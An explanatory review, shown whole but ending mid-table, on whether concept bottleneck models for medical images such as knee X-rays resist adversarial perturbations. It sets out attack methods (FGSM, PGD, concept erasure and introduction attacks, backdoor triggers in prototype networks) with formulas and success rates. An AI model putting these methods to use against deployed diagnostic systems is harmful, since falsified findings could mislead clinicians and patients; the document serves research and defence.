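# Adversarial robustness of concept bottleneck models in medical imaging

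## Concept bottleneck models and adversarial perturbations

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an image in two steps. It first scores a short list of named findings, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray or an irregular border on a mole, and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint to see, designed to make a classifier err. CBMs are attractive in medical imaging mainly because a clinician can read the findings, check them against the image and correct them. This is much less useful if a tampered image can change the findings without anyone noticing.

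Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more or less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and little of their evidence is medical. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same dataset of bird photographs and 6 used knee X-rays.

### A model that grades knees

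Classifiers that predict named attributes first and the answer second go back at least to 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave them their present name and a general recipe: take an ordinary neural network, resize one of its inner layers to one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. Write $x$ for the image, $c$ for the list of $k$ concepts and $y$ for the label. A concept predictor $g$ turns the image into $k$ scores, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a prediction:

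$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

Nothing else connects the pixels to the label, hence "bottleneck".

Their medical example is grading knee osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of cartilage in the joint. Radiologists use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which *Stacked Ensemble of Fine-Tuned CNNs for Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading* (2025) describes as 0 for no disease, 1 for doubtful, 2 for minimal, 3 for moderate and 4 for severe. They judge the grade by eye from several signs at once. According to *ClinNet* (2026), grades differ noticeably between radiologists, especially in early disease.

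The knee model has ten concepts. Eight cover bone spurs (osteophytes) and hardened bone (sclerosis), each scored on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone. The other two are narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other findings, including cysts and calcium deposits, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The concept predictor is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on everyday photographs, and the label predictor is a small three-layer network.

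The original readers assessed most of these findings only in people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and filled in zeros, except for joint-space narrowing, which was available for all. The concepts therefore cannot separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the team merged the two grades, and the model predicts grades from 0 to 3.

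On that scale, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 with either of the two common training methods, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On bird photographs it did reduce accuracy, with 24.3% or 19.9% misclassified, depending on the training method, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Knee grading suits a bottleneck because radiologists define the grade by the same kind of findings that the bottleneck uses. The grade also depends mainly on one finding, the joint space. Without joint-space evidence, a newer grading system, *Knee-xRAI* (2026), recognised 0% of grade 4 knees, down from 88%, and 19% of grade 3 knees, down from 76%. Surgeons typically consider a knee replacement only from grade 3 upwards, so an error in this finding can change what treatment a patient is offered.

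The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study, and papers report its size in confusing ways. The cohort has 4,796 participants, according to the *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page of NIAMS, the US arthritis research institute that helps fund the study. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 participants, each observation being one knee of one patient at one of five visits. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022), the main attack study on these X-rays, refers to "about 36,000 patients", but that is the number of observations. The full archive, which also holds MRI scans, has about 26.6 million images, according to the UMB Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry.

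Observations of a person's two knees, or of the same knee a year apart, are far from independent, which matters when interpreting test results. Koh and colleagues put each patient in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and their test set of 11,320 observations comes from 1,295 people.

### Training and intervention

Training needs images that carry both kinds of annotation, the concepts and the label. Let $L_C$ measure the error on a concept and $L_Y$ the error on the label, with $i$ running over images and $j$ over concepts. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its outputs:

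$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both at once, on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f},\hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As it shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in the middle, and as it grows without limit the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. In joint training the error on the grade also shapes the concept scores, so a score can end up with information beyond what its name says, a problem known as leakage. (There is also an independent scheme, which fits the label predictor to the true concepts instead of the predicted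 ones.)

A clinician can intervene by correcting the model's concept scores. Suppose the model gives a knee a high score for a bone spur on the inner thigh bone and predicts grade 2. The radiologist looks at the film, sees that the "spur" is an imaging artefact, and sets the score to the value for "absent". The label predictor then runs again using only the ten scores, nine of them unchanged, and might now return grade 1. A radiologist who disagrees with an ordinary network's grade cannot tell it which finding it got wrong.

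Koh and colleagues simulated the procedure by using the recorded annotations in place of the radiologist. Correcting two of the ten concepts, in a fixed order chosen on separate data, cut the error on the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But the benefit depends on how the model is trained. In a joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 on the same knees, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the grade slightly worse, because the model's concept scores corresponded poorly to the findings they were named after. The recorded annotations are also an imperfect reference. Two experts read each X-ray for the grade and for joint-space narrowing, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but a single reader scored everything else.

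### Where medical concepts come from

The knee concepts come from expert annotation, which is the most direct source and the most expensive, because labeling $m$ concepts multiplies the annotation cost by $m$. Dermatology has a few datasets with expert-annotated concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues list SkinCon, with 3,230 images and 48 concepts, and Derm7pt, with 2,022 images and seven patterns that dermatologists look for under magnification. They mark the concepts in both as subjective.

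Radiology reports are a cheaper source of annotations because hospitals already have them. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, has labels for 14 findings, which software extracted from the reports. But a report may omit a finding either because the radiologist looked and saw nothing or because the finding was irrelevant to that patient. Skirzyński and colleagues count such omissions as missing annotations.

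A developer can also do without annotated concepts by taking scores from a vision-language model, which has learned from image-text pairs how well a phrase fits a picture. *Application Of Vision-Language Models For Assessing Osteoarthritis Disease Severity* (2024), for example, pairs OAI knee X-rays with captions such as "mild joint space narrowing". Label-free and post-hoc CBMs both build on this approach. A label-free CBM typically has a language model propose the concepts and a vision-language model score each image against them. A post-hoc CBM starts from an existing network. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as representing each concept as a direction among the network's internal features. These directions can come from a set of example images or from the text side of a vision-language model, and a simple label predictor goes on top.

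The saving probably comes with lower accuracy. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes, a method close to the post-hoc one, to predict the ten knee findings from an ordinary network, the average concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the CBMs. Robustness is also harder to test, because counting the concepts an attack has falsified requires knowing the true ones, and machine-made reference scores are themselves a model's output.

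### How an attack finds its perturbation

Medical image classifiers are as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as any others. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a brain tumour classifier whose accuracy fell from 87% to below 12% under attack. That classifier had no concept bottleneck.

The usual limit on an attacker is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the most that any single pixel may change. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an ordinary 8-bit image has steps of 1/255. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests medical imaging models, uses budgets from 2/255, close to imperceptible, to 32/255, clearly visible. The scale needs checking in every paper. For example, Sinha and colleagues give budgets of 0.2 for bird images, 30 for digits and 10 for knee X-rays. Their formula prescribes a 0 to 1 scale, but the last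 two budgets cannot be on it. If the X-ray budget is in grey levels out of 255, it would be about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a linear score, a weighted sum of pixels, is enough to explain why such small changes can have large effects. A 512 by 512 X-ray, the size in the knee model, has 262,144 pixels. Suppose every weight is plus or minus 0.01 and each pixel can change by at most 2/255. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the full 2/255 shifts the score by 2/255 × 0.01 × 262,144, or about 20.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.04. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

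The trick is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker feeds the image $x$ to the model, computes the loss $L$ (the model's error on the true label $y$, given its weights $\theta$), and works out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. Every pixel then moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

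This single step made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digit images at a perturbation budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It moves by a smaller amount $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and after each move pulls the image back to within the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

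$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big( x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM because the direction that most increases the loss changes as the image is perturbed, and FGSM computes the gradient only once. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same digit or small photograph and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better. This remains a conjecture, though a useful one, and PGD has become the standard test.

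Both methods assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must work from the model's outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers. The attacker may want any error at all or a specific one, such as a knee with severe disease being classified as healthy. To cause a specific error, the method lowers the loss on the attacker's chosen answer instead of raising the loss on the correct one.

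A CBM gives an attacker a choice of loss. An attack using $L_Y$ targets the grade, and the gradient passes from the grade through the ten concept scores to the pixels. An attack using $L_C$ for a single concept targets that concept. Combining the losses can push a concept away from its true value without changing the grade. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also describes perturbing the concept scores themselves, though that would require access to the software between the two stages.

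### Training against attacks

The standard defence is to let the model learn from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most for each training image. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on those worst cases. Running PGD on every batch before each update makes training take several times as long. If the worst-case loss were small for every image, no perturbation within the budget could succeed, but PGD only approximates the maximum, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

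Under the strongest white-box attacks they tried, Mądry and colleagues' networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. Under black-box attacks, accuracy was above 95% on the digits and 64% on the photographs. Training on random noise is no substitute for training on the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit networks on images with random changes of the same size, and FGSM still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, as often as it fooled a network trained without the noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the rate to 17.9%.

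In adversarial training of a CBM, the defender must choose which loss the inner attack increases. Training only against attacks on the grade does not specifically teach the model to keep its bone-spur score steady.

### Robust against what, and in which output

Medical papers use "robust" for several properties, and having one is weak evidence of having another. Noise, blur and other corruptions arise without anyone choosing them, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation for its effect on the model. In the X-ray calculation above, the chosen perturbation moved the score about 500 times as far as random changes of the same size, so a model that tolerates noise may still be vulnerable to attack.

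A new hospital poses a separate problem, because its machines, positioning habits and patients are different. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* ran a typical test of this, training a model on OAI knees and then checking it on 274 patients from a hospital in New Taipei City.

Spurious correlations are cues that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a marker that one clinic puts on its films. Koh and colleagues tested this problem with bird images in their only robustness experiment. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the CBMs misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. The team attributed this advantage to many species sharing a concept, so that the concept appears against many backgrounds. They warned that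 an arbitrary set of concepts might not help. Because nobody chose the background changes to defeat the model, the experiment does not show whether CBMs are adversarially robust.

Even with the adversary fixed, a CBM can fail in more than one output, and its predicted concepts can become wrong while its label stays the same. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a knee whose score for a bone spur on the outer thigh bone jumps to a very high value although the grade doesn't change. They worry that a doctor might treat a problem that does not exist. The grade can stay the same because the model computes it from ten concept scores, and many different combinations of scores give the same grade.

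An attack can also make the label wrong. At least one concept score must then have changed, because the label predictor has no other input, but the changes may be too small for a reader to notice. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) describes a hypothetical skin-lesion model in which an attacker suppresses "irregular border" and "asymmetric shape", so that the model classifies a malignant lesion as benign and the altered findings are consistent with that diagnosis.

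A perturbation can also make the displayed findings inconsistent with the displayed label, so that the findings, read in their clinical sense, would not justify it. A severely narrowed joint shown with the lowest grade would make a radiologist suspicious without a second look at the film. The lesion in Sridhar's example would not raise suspicion, and a radiologist could catch it only by going back to the image. An experiment that reports only label accuracy misses the false bone spur in Sinha and colleagues' example.

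Researchers who study CBMs under attack differ partly in which of these failures they count. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the bottleneck helps because passing a prediction through a few concepts removes the irrelevant variation that attacks exploit. Sinha and colleagues, and later Sridhar, see it as a liability because attackers can falsify the named concepts too. Zhang and colleagues think that the earlier papers conflict because they measured different things, and that the effect depends on what is perturbed, whether the concepts or the label are evaluated, and the task.

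## The view that a concept bottleneck makes a classifier harder to fool

The case for the bottleneck starts with how little of the image's information reaches the diagnosis. The knee model reduces 262,144 pixels to ten numbers, each representing something a radiologist could point to on the film. If the concept predictor responds only to features such as bone spurs and joint space, a faint pattern of pixel changes unrelated to them should leave the ten numbers roughly unchanged, and the grade should barely move. An ordinary network can use any pixel pattern that helped it predict the grade in training, including patterns no radiologist would notice, and attacks can exploit those.

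On this reasoning, sequential training should protect better than joint training, because joint training lets the error on the grade shape the concept scores. Rasheed and colleagues suspect that this is how fragile features get into the scores.

Named concepts may also make tampering visible. To make the model grade a severely arthritic knee as healthy, an attacker has to make it report a normal joint space, which the radiologist can check against the X-ray. With an ordinary network, only the grade changes. The argument is weaker for knees than for some other diagnoses, because the grade depends so heavily on joint space that an attacker may have to falsify only that finding. A diagnosis that depends equally on several findings would give the radiologist more chances to notice the tampering.

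### Digits and birds under attack

Rasheed and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, neither of them medical. One has handwritten digits with added annotations, such as whether a digit has curved or straight lines. The other is the bird dataset that most CBM research uses, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. On each dataset, they compared a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network. All three had the same layers and differed only in how they were trained, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. For the birds, the concept predictor was Inception V3, a standard image network, and the label predictor was a single layer that mapped the 112 concept scores to the 200 species.

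The team first attacked the models with white-box PGD. They then adversarially trained each model with PGD and attacked it again, adding two attacks not used in training, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest overall change to the image that produces an error. DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes.

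| Data | Adversarial training | Attack | Most accurate model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | PGD, budgets above 0.1 | Sequential CBM, 3.67 points ahead of the ordinary network |
| Birds | No | PGD, budgets 0.0005 to 0.001 | Ordinary network |
| Birds | No | PGD, budget 0.005 | Sequential CBM, 10.7 points ahead of the ordinary network |
| Digits | Yes | PGD | Ordinary network, slightly; the joint CBM coped better with budgets above those used in training |
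| Birds | Yes | PGD | Ordinary network, about 9 points ahead of the CBMs |
| Digits | Yes | Carlini-Wagner | Joint CBM, except at a budget of 0.1 |
| Digits | Yes | DeepFool | Ordinary network at first, sequential CBM above 0.1 |
| Birds | Yes | Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool | Ordinary network |

The 10.7-point lead on birds is the best evidence for the bottleneck. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels out of 255. The ordinary network leads only at budgets of at most a quarter of a grey level. Saving the attacked picture as an 8-bit file would round such small changes away, so the CBM's deficit at those budgets hardly matters in practice.

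Most of the sequential CBM's lead over the ordinary network comes from the order of training. It beat the joint CBM by 9.03 points on birds and 2.15 on digits, while the joint CBM beat the ordinary network by only about 1.7 and 1.5 points. Adding a concept layer without sequential training therefore gained less than two points. This fits the suspicion about joint training. The small gain on birds is not very surprising, because Rasheed and colleagues set the weight on the concepts to 0.01, and a joint CBM with a very small weight is close to an ordinary network.

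The digit results are weaker evidence about filtering than they seem, because one of the "concepts" is the digit itself. Ten units in the concept layer encode whether the image is a 0, a 1 and so on, so the bottleneck already contains the answer. In a separate experiment, the team started with this concept alone and added others one at a time, such as closed loops and intersecting lines. The sequential CBM was ahead of the ordinary network throughout, even when the digit's identity was its only concept. Filtering the image through meaningful findings can't explain the lead in that case, because the model had no such findings to use.

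Adding concepts had an erratic effect on robustness. The joint CBM was about as robust as the ordinary network until it had four extra concepts, when it suddenly became more robust than the sequential CBM. After that, its robustness rose and fell. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that some concepts help and others don't. That is plausible, but weaker than their original claim that compressing an image into concepts makes a classifier robust.

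The strongest evidence against this view is that the ordinary network overtakes the CBM after adversarial training. On bird images it led by about 9 points and was also more robust to attack budgets it had not trained on. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network's freedom to adjust any of its features in response to attacked images, while a CBM has to keep its features tied to a fixed list of concepts. The comparison after adversarial training is closer to practice, because a hospital worried about attacks would presumably use a model trained to resist them.

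The team still describes CBMs as inherently more robust. Their bird results support that only for models without adversarial training, and only under PGD, because they ran the other two attacks only on adversarially trained models. They also do not state how many steps PGD took, so part of the sequential CBM's lead could be gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attack. Zhang and colleagues later found that a CBM resisted some kinds of attack better than an ordinary network and others worse.

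### Why a narrow bottleneck can still be sensitive

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a bottleneck must reduce vulnerability. They define vulnerability as the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the image, or how fast the output changes as the pixels change:

$$V = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(g(x)) \big\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the concept predictor and $f$ the label predictor. The chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into two factors:

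$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_c f(c), \qquad c = g(x)$$

The first factor, $J_g$, contains the slope of every concept score with respect to every pixel, and the second contains the slope of the output with respect to every concept score. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the first factor is small because the concept predictor discards irrelevant variation, and that the second is small because the label predictor works on a compressed version of the image. They conclude that the product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network.

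The chain rule does not show that a concept bottleneck makes a classifier harder to fool, because it holds for any function with two stages, however large the slopes. It also holds for the ordinary network in their experiments, which has the same layers as the CBMs and which they also write as $f(g(x))$. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise that a trained concept predictor ignores irrelevant variation, which is what they needed to show.

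A single concept is enough for a counterexample. Let $x$ now be one number, the total evidence for a bone spur that the network has gathered from the pixels, with zero as the point of indecision. A common way to turn evidence into a score between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Compare a gentle concept predictor, $\sigma(x)$, with a steep one, $\sigma(20x)$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\sigma(x)\Big|_{x=0} = 0.25, \qquad \frac{d}{dx}\,\sigma(20x)\Big|_{x=0} = 20 \times 0.25 = 5$$

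If an attacker shifts the evidence from −0.05 to 0.05, the gentle score rises only from 0.49 to 0.51, but the steep score rises from 0.27 to 0.73, which changes the model's output from no spur to spur. Both bottlenecks have the same width. Training can push a model towards the steep version, because with yes-or-no annotations the loss keeps falling as correct scores get closer to 0 or 1.

The same example shows that a score's sensitivity to the evidence is different from the amount of information it carries. Both functions are reversible, so anyone with either score could work out $x$ exactly. The two scores therefore carry the same information about the evidence, although one function is twenty times as steep as the other. A hard threshold reduces the evidence to a yes or no, which carries at most one bit, yet an arbitrarily small change near the threshold can flip it.

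This matters because Rasheed and colleagues back up the chain-rule argument with one from information theory. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains for someone who has the image $X$, and $H(Y \mid X, C)$ the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the concepts $C$ as well. They look at the difference:

$$\Delta I = H(Y \mid X, C) - H(Y \mid X)$$

They take a negative value as a sign of a more reliable model, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* presents the measure as a possible proxy for a CBM's vulnerability to attack. The measure can't serve as that proxy, because a CBM computes its concept scores from the image, so someone who has the image gains nothing from also having the scores. The difference is therefore exactly zero for every such CBM, robust or fragile. It could be negative if $C$ stood for the concepts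 recorded by annotators, but it would then describe the annotations rather than the model.

A CBM may still be robust, since either factor in the chain rule may be small in a particular model. Something did make the sequential CBM more resistant to PGD on bird images without adversarial training. But a developer has to make these factors small through design or training, and then measure them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) attempts this for a related kind of model. It assumes that an attack will shift the concept scores and tries to keep the label correct anyway, which amounts to reducing the second factor.

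### A chest X-ray model for lung cancer

The most direct medical claim for this view concerns a CBM that detects lung cancer. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) built it in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, using MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with their radiology reports. Only 1,187 of the standard frontal images had the label "lung lesion", which they used as the marker for cancer. They added the same number of healthy scans and kept 238 of the 2,374 images for testing.

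A consultant radiologist read a random sample of 100 reports and marked the phrases that would matter in a visual diagnosis. This gave 28 concepts, 24 pointing to cancer and four to a healthy scan. Software then searched every report for these phrases, skipping mentions negated by phrases such as "no evidence of", and the matches served as the concept annotations.

In the first version, the highest-scoring concept was correct in only 27.3% of cases, and the top five captured only 74.9% of the concepts in the reports. Many of the 28 concepts were rare or nearly identical, so the radiologist merged them into six: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the area where vessels and airways enter the lung), irregular lung tissue, irregular mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and unremarkable. Accuracy for the top concept rose to 97.1%. Diagnosis also improved. With a decision tree as the label predictor,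 the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cancers into one number from 0 to 1, rose from 0.76 to 0.94. An ordinary Inception V3 network scored 0.78.

Concept accuracy jumped partly because choosing among six concepts is easier than choosing among 28. One of the six, "unremarkable", means healthy, so for half of the scans the correct concept is the label under another name, much as the digit's identity was in Rasheed and colleagues' first dataset. The other five concepts all point to cancer. Because the concepts are so close to the diagnosis, this bottleneck does not test whether detailed findings filter out an attack. The merged list is probably still the better clinical tool, since a radiologist has little use for a choice between "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities".

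In March 2025 the team revised the paper under the title *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection* and named the model ClinicXAI. According to the new abstract, ClinicXAI was significantly more resilient than the original Inception V3 network to a series of widely used attacks. The abstract gives no figures, budgets or names of attacks, and the 2024 version contains no attack experiment.

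The result of such a test would depend heavily on the label predictor. The 2024 team preferred the decision tree, which splits on yes-or-no thresholds and so has no useful gradient. Attacks like PGD on the diagnosis cannot get through the tree without a workaround, which could make ClinicXAI look more robust than it is. The claim deserves some weight because it is the only direct comparison on medical images that supports this view, but much less than the bird results, which include margins and attack budgets.

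The same three researchers have published attack results for chest X-rays, though on other models. In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) altered the findings in a radiology report, used an image generator to create a matching X-ray, and tested seven ordinary classifiers on the result. Some alterations only replaced one sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease. For example, a report of fluid around the lung might instead mention the curved upper edge that such fluid forms on an X-ray. The diagnosis should not change, but on average the classifiers got 47% of these images wrong.

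If the filtering argument is right, a CBM should do better here, because both signs are evidence for the same disease. This is worth testing, as none of the seven classifiers was a CBM. The 47% also calls for caution, because some of the errors may have little to do with the altered finding. The generator draws a whole new image instead of perturbing the original, and the classifiers were not very accurate on real X-rays either.

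*Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yan et al., 2023) uses "robust" to mean resistant to spurious correlations rather than to adversarial attacks. A bottleneck may well help with spurious correlations. If no concept corresponds to a clinic's marker on the film, for example, the label predictor cannot use the marker directly. But an attacker doesn't depend on a cue that was already in the training data, and can choose a perturbation that changes the scores of the legitimate concepts.

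### Named concepts and hidden triggers

The best support for the argument that named concepts expose tampering comes from a comparison with prototype networks, another kind of interpretable model. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of the image with stored patches from training images, and it shows the matching patches as its explanation. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked such networks in two ways.

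In their first attack, Baniecki and Biecek replaced the stored patches in a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. Their best model still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when it used bird patches. A second model still identified 83.6% of the birds when it used car patches, but it gave absurd explanations, such as matching a bird's eye to a headlight. Accuracy alone gave little sign that anything was wrong. They argue that this attack has no equivalent in a CBM, because people have labelled the concepts and there are no stored patches to replace.

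The second attack was a backdoor, which requires access to the training process. The attacker trains the model on images that carry a small trigger, here a patch in one corner, and a false label. The finished model works normally until an image contains the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek did this to prototype networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays. In the most vulnerable skin-lesion model, accuracy on clean images went from 87.6% to 87.5%, and the trigger changed the prediction 91.0% of the time. They trained this version to keep its explanations close to the original ones, so that the trigger would usually not show up in them. Another version produced new explanations that supported the false answer, and its trigger worked 97.3% of the time.

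Baniecki and Biecek think that a backdoor would be much easier to discover in a CBM. If a trigger makes a CBM predict an irregular border on a mole with a smooth one, a dermatologist can look at the mole and see that the prediction is wrong. A highlighted patch with no named feature gives the dermatologist little to check. They also expect a model with a restricted list of concepts to have fewer shortcuts, and note that any remaining shortcuts would have names. They therefore recommend considering CBMs for applications where security matters.

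However, they ran no experiment on a CBM, and their own medical results show how much of this argument depends on the reader. The prototype network they attacked computes its label only from its prototype scores, just as a CBM computes its label only from its concept scores, and this structure did not stop the backdoor. Any additional protection in a CBM would have to come from the concept names, which help only if they are accurate and someone compares them with the image.

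Baniecki and Biecek themselves suggest that an attacker could target the generation and labelling of concepts, which other models handle in label-free CBMs. In March 2025 they wrote that no work yet existed on backdoor attacks against CBMs, but other researchers had already published such an attack.

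## The view that named concepts give an attacker more to attack

An ordinary knee classifier outputs only a grade, but the knee CBM also outputs ten findings. An attacker can falsify any of these eleven outputs, and a doctor may act on any of them. Sinha and colleagues exploit this by falsifying the concepts while keeping the label the same. Sridhar changes the label by changing the concepts as little as possible.

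### False findings beside an unchanged grade

Sinha and colleagues set up their attack as a maximisation with two limits. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the concept scores most, while no pixel moves by more than the budget $\epsilon$ and the label stays the same:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(x+\delta)) = f(g(x))$$

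Here $D$ measures how far the targeted scores have moved in the direction the attacker wants. A concept counts as present when its score reaches a cut-off, which is 0.5 for yes-or-no concepts. The attack comes in three versions:

- Erasure lowers the score of a present concept until it falls below the cut-off.
- Introduction raises the scores of absent concepts above the cut-off.
- Confounding removes present concepts and adds absent ones with a single perturbation.

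A small invented model shows how the label can stay fixed. It scores three signs of melanoma in a picture of a mole: an irregular border, asymmetry, and a blue-white veil, which is a hazy bluish patch. The scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The label predictor computes a margin $m$ and predicts melanoma when the margin is above zero:

$$m = 2\,c_{\text{border}} + 1.5\,c_{\text{asymmetry}} + c_{\text{veil}} - 2.5 = 1.6 + 1.05 + 0.6 - 2.5 = 0.75$$

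Suppose an attacker lowers the veil score from 0.6 to 0.3, which reduces the margin by 0.3, and raises the border score from 0.8 to 0.95, which restores it. The margin is still 0.75 and the diagnosis is still melanoma, but the model no longer reports a veil. With three concepts and one margin, the scores can move in two independent directions without changing the margin, and with ten concepts they can move in nine. The knee model's label predictor is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly for small changes, so an attacker has much the same freedom there.

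The number of concepts above the cut-off changes in jumps, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. Sinha and colleagues use the scores themselves instead and follow the gradient of a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) = \alpha P + \beta D$$

The term $P$ is high when the model still gives the original label a high score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between keeping the label and changing the concepts. Each step moves every pixel by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the sum, much as PGD does. The attack stops when the label changes, when the perturbation reaches the budget, or after 1,000 steps for erasure and 5,000 for the other two versions. The knee model outputs a continuous number instead of a grade, so its $P$ penalises any change from the original number. The paper sets no limit on how much change still counts as the same grade.

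A false finding can matter even when the grade is right, because the grade leaves out details that affect treatment. Two knees of the same grade can have lost cartilage on different sides, and a surgeon choosing between a partial and a total knee replacement needs to know which side. Sinha and colleagues fear that the patient in their false bone spur example might receive expensive medicine or even surgery. Erasure could instead lead a doctor to overlook a real problem.

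These attacks may also be harder to notice than an attack on the grade. A radiologist may look again if the grade clashes with the film, but a correct grade gives them some reason to trust the findings next to it. Sinha and colleagues add that a missing finding is especially hard to spot when patients with the same label do not all have the same findings, as is normal in medicine.

### How often the attacks succeeded

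Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, bird photographs and the OAI knee X-rays. They excluded images that the model labelled wrongly or whose concepts it already predicted badly, meaning at most 60% of concepts correct for digits and birds, or a typical error of 0.6 or more for knees. The knee models' typical concept error over the whole dataset is 0.56 to 0.58, so the filter probably removed many X-rays. The knee results therefore describe cases where the model worked fairly well.

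Because knee findings have continuous scores rather than being present or absent, the team did not run the introduction attack on knees. They counted an erasure as successful when the score moved by more than 2 in either direction, about 3.5 times the models' typical error. They believed a change of that size could significantly change a diagnosis.

The table compares the two usual training methods. As a control, it also includes an ordinary attack that targets the joint model's label and ignores the concepts.

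| Attack | What the figure measures | Data | Label attack, joint CBM | Concept attack, joint CBM | Concept attack, sequential CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Targeted concepts flipped | Digits | 4% | 67% | 44% |
| Erasure | Targeted concepts flipped | Birds | 1% | 66% | 56% |
| Erasure | Targeted concepts flipped | Knees | 0% | 62% | 54% |
| Introduction | False concepts added, relative to the original number | Digits | 53% | 114% | 71% |
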